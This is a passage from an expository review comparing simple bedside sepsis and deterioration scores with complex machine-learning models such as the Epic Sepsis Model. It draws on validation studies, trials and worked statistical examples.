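The gain also went mostly to the sickest patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version of the study that later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The model's advantage was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS total of 0 to 4, and 78.1 among those with 7 or more. Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable. This is reasonable, but NEWS has already flagged these patients. Used this way, the model would mainly help staff decide whom to see first, and would not help a patient whose NEWS total was misleadingly low.

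### Predicting sepsis

qSOFA is simple, but at its usual threshold it misses most patients with sepsis. On the St. Louis wards, Yu and colleagues found that it caught 33% of cases, while NEWS2 caught 76%. *Performance of the National Early Warning Score 2 for diagnosing bacterial sepsis* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed 120 patients with suspected bacterial infection in a Vietnamese hospital. Of the 83 with sepsis, 17 scored 2 or more on qSOFA, while 59 scored 5 or more on NEWS2.

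AUROC doesn't show this problem. In the Vietnamese study, it was 0.73 for qSOFA and 0.75 for NEWS2, not a significant difference. AUROC partly measures how well qSOFA separates patients who score 1 from those who score 0, but an alert that requires 2 points won't go off for either group.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommends NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS or SIRS over qSOFA as a single screening tool for acutely ill hospital patients, based on moderate-certainty evidence. NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* gives qSOFA's lower sensitivity as the reason. Yu and colleagues found that SIRS had a slightly lower AUROC than qSOFA (0.74 against 0.75) but caught twice as many cases at the usual thresholds, so AUROC alone does not readily explain why SIRS is recommended. Clinicians can calculate all four recommended scores by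 hand.

The best recent result for a complex sepsis score comes from the Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI-based diagnostic test that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, tested it on 6,027 adults with suspected infection at seven American hospital sites. These are the AUROCs:

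| Score | Sepsis | Death in hospital | Admission to intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| SOFA | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| NEWS | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| qSOFA | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| SIRS | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The ImmunoScore's lead over NEWS is large for sepsis (0.13) but only 0.04 for admission to intensive care. It also beat two common blood tests for infection and inflammation, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, which scored 0.70 and 0.61 for sepsis. But the ImmunoScore includes blood tests and NEWS doesn't, so comparing the two can't show how much of the gain comes from those measurements and how much from a complicated way of combining them. A fairer test of complexity would compare the ImmunoScore with a simple score that uses the same measurements.

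Loots, Smits and colleagues (2022), in *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis in adult primary care patients*, came close to that test. They studied 357 acutely ill adults whom Dutch GPs visited at home outside office hours, 42% of whom had sepsis. One model was a logistic regression that used exact values, including a curve for age. The simplified model gives one point each for:

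- age over 65
- temperature above 38°C
- systolic pressure of 110 mmHg or less
- heart rate above 110
- oxygen saturation of 95% or less
- altered mental state

Both models had an AUROC of 0.80, and adding lactate and procalcitonin to the regression did not change this. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.79, and the GPs' own estimates of the chance of sepsis had one of 0.73. The simplified model left out breathing rate because heart rate worked just as well and is easier for a GP to measure.

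The study was small enough that it could easily have missed a difference of a few hundredths. The researchers also chose the simplified model's cut-offs by how well they worked in these same patients. Tests on emergency patients from two other hospitals are more informative. In one group of 440, the model using exact values had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.80 for the one using points. In the other group, of 1,340, both models had an AUROC of 0.70. Rounding the inputs into points therefore sometimes loses accuracy, though here the loss was much smaller than the loss from moving to a different hospital.

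### Why each extra input adds less

A score built from 97 measurements is usually not far better than a useful score built from seven, because the measurements provide overlapping information. A patient who is becoming seriously ill often has a faster pulse, faster breathing and lower blood pressure together, so someone who already knows two of these learns less from the third.

A simplified model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every input follows a bell curve, and the average patient with sepsis is one standard deviation higher on each input than the average patient without it. If any two inputs have a correlation of r within each group, the best possible score from n inputs has:

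AUROC = Φ(√(k/2)), where k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula gives these results:

| Number of inputs | AUROC if inputs are unrelated (r = 0) | AUROC if inputs overlap (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The gains shrink as inputs are added, even when the inputs are unrelated, because the score has less room to improve. They shrink much sooner when the inputs overlap, and the AUROC then cannot exceed 0.84 however many inputs the developer adds. In practice, developers also tend to start with the most informative measurements, so later ones are often weaker as well as redundant.

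This suggests looking for inputs that add new information, which may be very easy to collect. The Danish researchers tested a version of NEWS without blood pressure and temperature, which had an AUROC of 0.879. Adding age and sex raised it to 0.908, slightly above the full NEWS. Laboratory tests, medical history and boosted trees together added only another 0.024. In the Vietnamese study, Le and colleagues combined NEWS2 with age, sex, route of admission and other illnesses, and the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.82. They fitted and tested that model on the same 120 patients, so the true gain is probably smaller. Age was the only addition with a clear effect of its own.

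These results suggest that leaving age out of NEWS makes it somewhat less accurate, and that a hospital could regain part of that accuracy with a model that people can still follow.

### How the test itself can change the gap

Uncertain sepsis labels make good scores look worse, because a wrong label counts against a score that ranked the patient correctly. Loots and colleagues asked panels of three doctors to decide from medical records who had sepsis. Agreement within the panels averaged 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

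When the labelling errors are unrelated to the scores, the effect is easy to calculate:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of patients labelled septic who really have sepsis, and b is the share of the other patients who have it. Suppose a is 80% and b is 5%. A score with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.80, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.725. The true gap of 0.10 would shrink to a measured gap of 0.075, which a small study could miss.

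Errors in the labels can also create a false gap in accuracy if they favour one score. One of the Dutch hospitals in the external test used an older definition of sepsis based on SIRS, and Loots and colleagues suspect that this made NEWS look better there, since SIRS and NEWS share several measurements. Complex models have more ways to benefit from how sepsis is labelled. If the label depends on staff having taken cultures and given antibiotics, a model that knows which tests staff ordered can learn to recognise patients they already suspect of having sepsis, and so predict the label without telling them anything new. The same concern appears in validations of the Epic Sepsis Model.

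The choice of outcome may explain why studies disagree about the Epic Deterioration Index. It appeared to do better than NEWS in two earlier studies, but Edelson and colleagues point out that one of them counted calls to a rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the bedside) as deterioration. If staff called the team because they had seen a high Epic score, the score helped cause the event it was predicting. Transfer to intensive care is also a staff decision, and it can depend on whether a bed is free. Death is less affected by such decisions, but if a score predicts a death that treatment then prevents, the prediction is counted as wrong. The Danish researchers reweighted their data to reduce this problem.

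A score's measured accuracy also depends on how long before the onset of sepsis it is tested. Yu and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.80 for NEWS2 at onset but only about 0.74 six hours earlier, when a warning would be more useful. If one study tests a complex score at onset and another tests a simple one six hours before, the complex score gets an advantage of about 0.06 from timing alone. The time of onset is also uncertain, because the Sepsis-3 definition does not specify one. Yu and colleagues used the time when clinicians first suspected infection.

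### Whether patients do better

A score can rank patients very well and still have almost no effect on their care. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes an emergency department trial in which a machine-learning score called RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84, higher than the standard scores. Yet doctors changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients in the group that received the score, and admissions and lengths of stay were similar in both groups. Studies of patient outcomes therefore test the score together with the staff's response to it, and many can't reliably separate the two.

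*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared sepsis patients at two San Diego emergency departments before and after the hospitals switched on COMPOSER, a neural network with about 150 inputs. The death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative fall of 17%, and staff completed the recommended sepsis treatments more often. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after study can't separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as staffing, training or the mix of infections.

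The Epic Deterioration Index shows how much the response to a score can matter. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals, which began automatically alerting rapid response teams when a patient's score became very high. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier* (2026), deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The teams assessed 37.5% of the patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. The hospitals had also trained staff and spent several years refining the programme, and one of the senior researchers credits "the partnership around the algorithm" for the benefit. This is plausible because Edelson and colleagues found the same index less accurate than NEWS. NEWS alerts sent to the same teams might have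 worked as well, but the study did not test them.

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, another machine-learning system for sepsis, in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*. They followed 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals, all of whom had triggered an alert before anyone gave them antibiotics. Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than the rest. Because every patient had an alert, the study compares fast responses with slow ones and can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians may also respond fastest on well-staffed shifts, or to patients whose sepsis is easiest to recognise and treat.

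A regression discontinuity study handles this kind of problem better. It compares patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be alike in almost everything except the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this design to study the Epic Deterioration Index in 9,938 patients at Stanford. Patients who crossed the threshold appeared less likely to need a rapid response call, intensive care or resuscitation. The design can only estimate the effect for patients near the threshold, which was a score of 65. Edelson and colleagues calculate that at this threshold the index would have caught only 30% of the deteriorations in their own study.

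Randomised trials give the strongest evidence, and two of them tested very different scores. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to either a machine-learning score based on nurses' records or usual care. NEJM Clinician reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Nurses tend to record more about patients who worry them, so this model may work largely by passing on the nurses' concern.

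The other trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024), switched on automatic qSOFA alerts in 45 Saudi Arabian wards in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. So a three-item score that misses most cases of sepsis at its usual threshold may still save lives if software calculates it for every patient and nurses receive the result.

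Results elsewhere are mixed for both kinds of score. The 2026 review *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* reports that automated sepsis screening, with or without AI, has not consistently improved care or outcomes. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that systematic reviews and randomised trials have found no clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores. To show that complexity itself saves lives, researchers would have to randomise wards between a complex score and a simple one and give both groups the same staff, training and response to an alert, which none of these outcome studies did.

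## The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used score with undisclosed workings

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use medical record software from Epic Systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside this software. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold their hospital has chosen. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that 170 customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, were using the model.

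The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was fairly simple in form, but Epic kept it proprietary. The second is much more complex. Independent researchers have tested both, so their results can show how much of the trouble came from secrecy and how much from complexity.

### What customers could see

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. The penalty changes how the computer chooses the weights. It looks for those that minimise:

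misfit to past patients + λ × total size of the weights

The developer sets λ, which controls how heavily large weights count against the model. A feature keeps a large weight only if it clearly improves the fit, which makes the model less likely to learn chance patterns in the data.

Epic's director of nursing said in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* (Healthcare IT News) that the company had studied hundreds of possible variables and chosen 50, including vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, past hospital visits and medication orders. Version 1 simply added its terms together, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept its workings secret.

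Epic disputes that the model was secret. The company told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and that its customer website gave accuracy figures and information about training. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports a company statement that customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

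If that is right, a hospital administrator could look up the formula, but a researcher without a customer's login could not, and a nurse who received an alert would have had to ask the administrator. Customers could also read Epic's own accuracy figures, but until 2021 they had little independent evidence to compare them with.

### Michigan, Houston and North Carolina

Researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It covered 38,455 stays at their hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documents.

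At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Most of those were already getting timely antibiotics, and only 183 were not. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late. These 183 patients were 7% of all sepsis cases, but news reports described them as 7% of the cases that clinicians had missed. The model must have flagged more than 7% of those missed cases.

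Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That last point is fair if a hospital can manage 38 assessments for each of those patients. The rest of the reply is weaker. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that hospitals also could not adjust the weights, which were fixed in version 1.

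Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a better and more generous explanation of the gap. He told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and left out scores from after clinicians had acted. Cull and colleagues later tested version 1 against diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. They also found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after their hospital introduced alerts from the model, but Dutta and colleagues warn that staff may have started to record milder cases as sepsis.

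Other hospitals also got low results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The 11 results are not fully independent, because two come from the same Michigan hospital in overlapping years and the other nine come from a single study.

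In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston (Harris County). Counting an alert as correct only if it came within the six hours before sepsis began, they found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. The sensitivity calculation excludes 1,703 patients with sepsis who had an alert at some other time, and including them lowers it to 10%. Over the whole hospital stay, the model flagged 41% of patients with sepsis, and 31% of flagged patients had sepsis.

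The timing of the alerts was a bigger problem than their accuracy. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Some of this delay may come from the display, because staff saw an alert only when they opened the patient's chart.

Neither study compared the model with a simple score. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, did so for 60,507 admissions to five hospitals in North Carolina. They also recorded when each score reached its threshold, relative to a point 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. The model's threshold here is 8, the top of the range that Epic recommended:

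| Score | Sepsis admissions flagged | Other admissions flagged | Sepsis flagged before clinicians acted | Median delay after that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | 85% | 27% | 20% | 68 minutes |
| qSOFA | 83% | 31% | 25% | 74 minutes |
| SOFA | 97% | 57% | 37% | 28 minutes |
| SIRS | 95% | 58% | 43% | 7 minutes |

SIRS flags more than half of all patients, so it flags many of them early, which may partly explain why it looks the most timely. Four of the five hospitals also used SIRS alerts in their emergency departments, and those alerts may have prompted some of the orders used to measure timeliness. At a threshold of 5, the Epic model caught as many cases as SIRS with fewer false alarms, flagging 47% of admissions without sepsis compared with 58% for SIRS.

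The comparison with qSOFA is more informative because the two scores flagged similar numbers of patients. The Epic model, which uses 50 variables, was slightly more accurate than qSOFA, which uses three bedside observations, but slightly less likely to flag a patient before clinicians acted. qSOFA did far better in this study than on the St. Louis wards, probably because Schertz and colleagues counted a patient as flagged if the score reached 2 at any time during the stay.

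### How a model can repeat what the doctor already thinks

A likely cause of the late alerts is that the model's 50 variables included orders for common antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could use a doctor's suspicion as evidence of sepsis.

Suppose an invented logistic regression gives an antibiotic order a weight of 1.5, and the hospital sets its alert at a risk of 6%.

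- At 14:00, a doctor examines a patient, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model's latest estimate of the risk is 2%.
- At 14:15, the software recalculates the score. The new order adds 1.5 to the sum, which multiplies the odds of sepsis by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The risk rises to 8% and an alert appears.
- At 16:00, a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

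A researcher who checks only whether the alert came before 16:00 will record a correct prediction with 1 hour and 45 minutes of warning, even though the doctor had already ordered the treatment and learned nothing from the alert. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

Fitting the weights by computer is likely to produce such a model, because nearly all patients with a sepsis diagnosis have had antibiotics, so an antibiotic order predicts the diagnosis very well. Epic made this worse by defining the onset of sepsis as the time when the clinician intervenes. Under that definition, the best way to predict sepsis is to look for signs that a clinician is about to intervene or just has.

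Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They gave each patient the highest score that the model had produced before a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

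| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The second row shows the usual way to test a sepsis model. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, so many of the scores in that row still came after someone suspected sepsis. In the last row, the model did no better than chance, and a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital.

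The AUROC was 0.55 with a cut-off at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, and 0.49 with a cut-off at the first blood culture or lactate test. Clinicians often order the tests first, and the tests are just as clear a sign that they suspect sepsis. Removing antibiotic orders from the model might therefore not have been enough to fix the problem. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that several of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*).

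The last drop may be partly due to cutting records short, which leaves the model with fewer readings and fewer chances to produce a high score. Kamran and colleagues tried to allow for this in further analyses. Even so, a score has to be useful at this early point to speed up treatment.

### What a reader of the formula could have found

Publishing the formula would have helped expose one of these faults sooner, the use of antibiotic orders as an input. Anyone with the list of inputs could have asked why a model meant to give early warning included these orders, and their weight would have shown roughly how much they mattered. Epic's director of nursing even publicly named medication orders as an input.

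Epic says administrators could look up the formula's weights, but researchers at hospitals that used the model didn't always know them. Schertz and colleagues, who worked at such hospitals, knew that an antibiotic order raised the score but describe the size of the increase as unknown.

The formula would also not have shown how much the leak mattered in practice. That depends on how often clinicians act before the model flags a patient, and a weight of 1.5 is harmless if they rarely do. Kamran and colleagues had to check the times of orders in patient records to learn that clinicians had acted first in 85% of cases.

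Other faults do not appear in the formula. Two models can have identical weights even if one developer defined sepsis by billing codes and the other by organ failure. A reader could discover that Epic had used billing codes only from an account of how the company built the model. Such an account may be more useful to a hospital than the weights, because staff would have learned from it that "onset" meant the moment when a clinician intervened.

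A hospital also could not have learned from any document how well the model would work on its own patients. The study that supplied most of Patel and colleagues' sites covered nine hospitals, all using the same formula. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports the study's finding that version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

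A score's alerts can also change because the patients change, even when the formula stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts as COVID-19 arrived. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with a daily alert rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned surgery, but total alerts still rose by 43%. A hospital could notice this change just by counting its alerts. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers did not check whether the extra alerts were correct, and many may have been, since the remaining patients were sicker.

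### Version 2

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new version in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022. The changes still address much of what the critics said. Epic adopted the Sepsis-3 definition. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, it also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it.

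Version 2 also changed the form of the calculation to gradient-boosted trees, the same method eCARTv5 uses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 66 features, chosen from 900 candidates. That is only 16 more than version 1, but the trees make the model much harder to follow, even for a customer who can see every tree.

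Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the four, the researchers found the score in each system that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score |
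|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. Version 2 was better in every system and at every threshold.

Version 2 also passed a version of Kamran and colleagues' test. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROCs fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals around Boston. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, they found no drop in AUROC when they stopped counting scores at the first antibiotic or culture order. Shortened records alone are therefore unlikely to explain why version 1's performance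 fell so sharply. But when Dutta and colleagues stopped at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Version 2 may still draw on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis in some hospitals.

The 60% figure excludes patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out because Version 2 gives unreliable scores in that hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Hardly any score could have given these patients much warning, but a hospital should know that the model does not cover them.

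### One number, several meanings

A score of 20 is well above the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, but well below the equivalent threshold in the other three systems. Epic's suggested starting threshold is 25, according to Tuttle and colleagues, which would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% elsewhere. In Boston, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was only 9.

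Part of this variation comes from differences between patients. The NEWS2 total that catches 60% of sepsis cases would probably vary between systems too. But a NEWS2 total of 7 is calculated from the same chart everywhere. With version 2, a doctor who changes hospitals can't tell whether a 20 at one and a 35 at the other reflect different patients or differently tuned models.

As with eCARTv5, the scores are not probabilities. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, the PPV never rose above 50%, even at very high scores.

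False alarms remain the main weakness, and they look worse when researchers count individual scores instead of patients. A patient who stays for five days gets 480 scores. Researchers usually keep only the highest one, but nurses have to respond to alerts as they come. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

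Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They got an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% when they counted patients, but only 0.62 and 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, when they counted scores. They argue that the first method overstates a model's performance because it compares a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset with other patients' highest score over their whole stay. Their own method is probably harsher than most because it compares patients at the same number of hours after admission, which removes the easy contrast between new arrivals and settled patients. Wong and colleagues also counted individual scores and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours.

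Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, and the silence that followed blocked the later, correct alert.

### Did complexity make the difference?

The more complex version did better than version 1, and people who want hospitals to prefer readable models have to accept that. Version 1 was a weighted sum that an administrator could look up, but its accuracy was poor in most places where researchers tested it.

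It is less clear that the switch to trees caused the improvement, because Epic changed the definition of sepsis, the use of antibiotic orders and the training data at the same time. Wong and colleagues also judged both versions by the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic had used to build version 2 but not version 1. A logistic regression with the new definition, the new inputs and local tuning might have closed much of the gap, but none of these studies included one.

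Two of the other explanations look less important. Local tuning may not have mattered much, because Tuttle and colleagues used the untuned version and still got 0.86 by the usual method. Visible alerts may have biased the four-system study, where staff saw alerts from version 2 but not version 1, because an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. But this bias was probably small, since Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from clinicians and got 0.89, well within the range of the four systems.

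None of the three studies tested NEWS2 on the same patients. Version 1 performed about as well as qSOFA, and the Epic Deterioration Index, a related model, did no better than NEWS. So the evidence that version 2 outperforms version 1 doesn't yet show how much better it is than a score a nurse can add up, such as NEWS2.

Researchers found the most damaging evidence against version 1 without the formula, by comparing stored scores with what happened to patients. In 2021, Habib, Lin and Grant called for proprietary models to undergo this kind of external validation before wide use, in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the Michigan study. They wanted health systems to employ data scientists who could do it locally, much as they already support clinicians who adapt national guidelines. They also feared that more complex models "may present insurmountable barriers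 to local external validation", in which case developers would have to publish more or share code and data on request.

So far, several teams have overcome these barriers. They tested version 2 within four years of its release, using much the same methods that had worked for version 1, because accuracy can be tested the same way whether a model is a weighted sum or a thousand trees. They did need a hospital that ran the model and kept its scores. These teams worked at large health systems with their own data specialists, and a small hospital may have nobody to do this work. Local tuning adds to the work because each hospital has to test its own copy, so in that respect Habib and colleagues were right to worry.

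Good evidence also doesn't reach every hospital that could use it. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organisations using version 1 and 78 using version 2. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study.

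## Methods for building short scores, and what they lose

None of the studies of Epic's second model tested how well a carefully built simple score would have done on the same patients. Developers can build such a score in several ways, all of which discard information, whether by leaving out features, sorting exact readings into bands or rounding the weights. The resulting loss of accuracy ranges from almost none to a good deal.

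### What expert panels keep and leave out

qSOFA began as a statistical model. Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, took 148,907 hospital encounters with suspected infection in Pennsylvania and used half of them to build the score. Because sepsis has no definitive test, they predicted death in hospital instead, on the assumption that infected patients die far more often if they have sepsis. They worked in four steps:

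1. They turned each measurement into a yes-or-no item. For the cut-off, they took the value that came closest to catching every death with no false alarms, and rounded it to a whole number.
2. They treated missing readings as normal, as a clinician would at the bedside.
3. They added items to a logistic regression one at a time and kept an item only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty.
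4. They gave each of the three remaining items one point, whatever its weight in the regression.

The penalty came from the Bayesian information criterion, which the developer tries to make as small as possible:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of weights in the model, n is the number of patients, and L is the probability the model assigns to their actual outcomes. With about 74,000 encounters, ln(n) is 11.2, so a new item had to lower −2 ln(L) by more than 11.2 to stay in the model.

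Seymour and colleagues describe the fourth step as "favoring simplicity over accuracy", but it seems to have reduced accuracy very little outside intensive care. There, in the other half of the encounters, qSOFA predicted death with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.79 for the much longer SOFA. In intensive care, qSOFA's AUROC was only 0.66, against 0.74 for SOFA. Many patients in intensive care are on sedatives or ventilators, which probably makes breathing rate and alertness less informative.

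Short scores also offer fewer thresholds to choose from, a loss that AUROC barely reflects. The team chose a threshold of 2 points before analysing the data. At that threshold, qSOFA misses most patients with sepsis, as the St. Louis results showed, but the only lower option is 1 point, which flags anyone with a single abnormal item. A hospital using NEWS2 can make a smaller adjustment by moving its threshold from 5 to 4 or 6.

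The task force behind Sepsis-3 also had to choose a score for organ failure. The Logistic Organ Dysfunction System (LODS) uses more measurements than SOFA and weights the organs differently. Its AUROC in intensive care was 0.75, not significantly better than SOFA's 0.74. According to *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions*, the task force chose SOFA because it was simpler.

Expert judgment shaped SOFA-2 more than data did. Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of the Sequential Organ Failure* how a panel of 60 specialists agreed on definitions and cut-offs through repeated rounds of voting. The panel proposed eight organ systems, adding the gut and the immune system to the original six. Ranzani and colleagues then tested the proposals on patient records.

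Both additions failed, for different reasons. Among 406,469 Austrian patients, the gut score had no association with death in intensive care. White blood cell counts had a U-shaped association, with more deaths at both low and high counts. The panel still rejected the immune score because it lacked content validity, meaning it did not properly capture what the experts meant by a failing immune system. Under the project's rules, content validity took precedence over predictive accuracy. An algorithm that selected only for accuracy might well have kept the white cell count.

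The score used to identify sepsis has no immune component, even though sepsis is by definition a dysregulated response to infection. But a clinician who sees 2 points for the kidneys knows they refer to kidney function. The points would have been harder to interpret if the panel had included whatever measurements predicted death.

The panel also wanted the score to be easy to use. The new lung cut-offs fall in equal steps (300, 225, 150 and 75), and the upper liver cut-offs double from 3 to 6 to 12. Ranzani and colleagues also had a decision-tree program choose cut-offs from the data, and the results broadly supported the panel's cut-offs. The published table still has 17 footnotes, so the score isn't short in every sense.

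### From regression weights to points

Most developers who start with a regression get points by dividing every weight by the smallest one and rounding. Here is an invented example:

| Item | Regression weight | Divided by 0.41 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.83 | 2.02 | 2 |
| New confusion | 1.30 | 3.17 | 3 |

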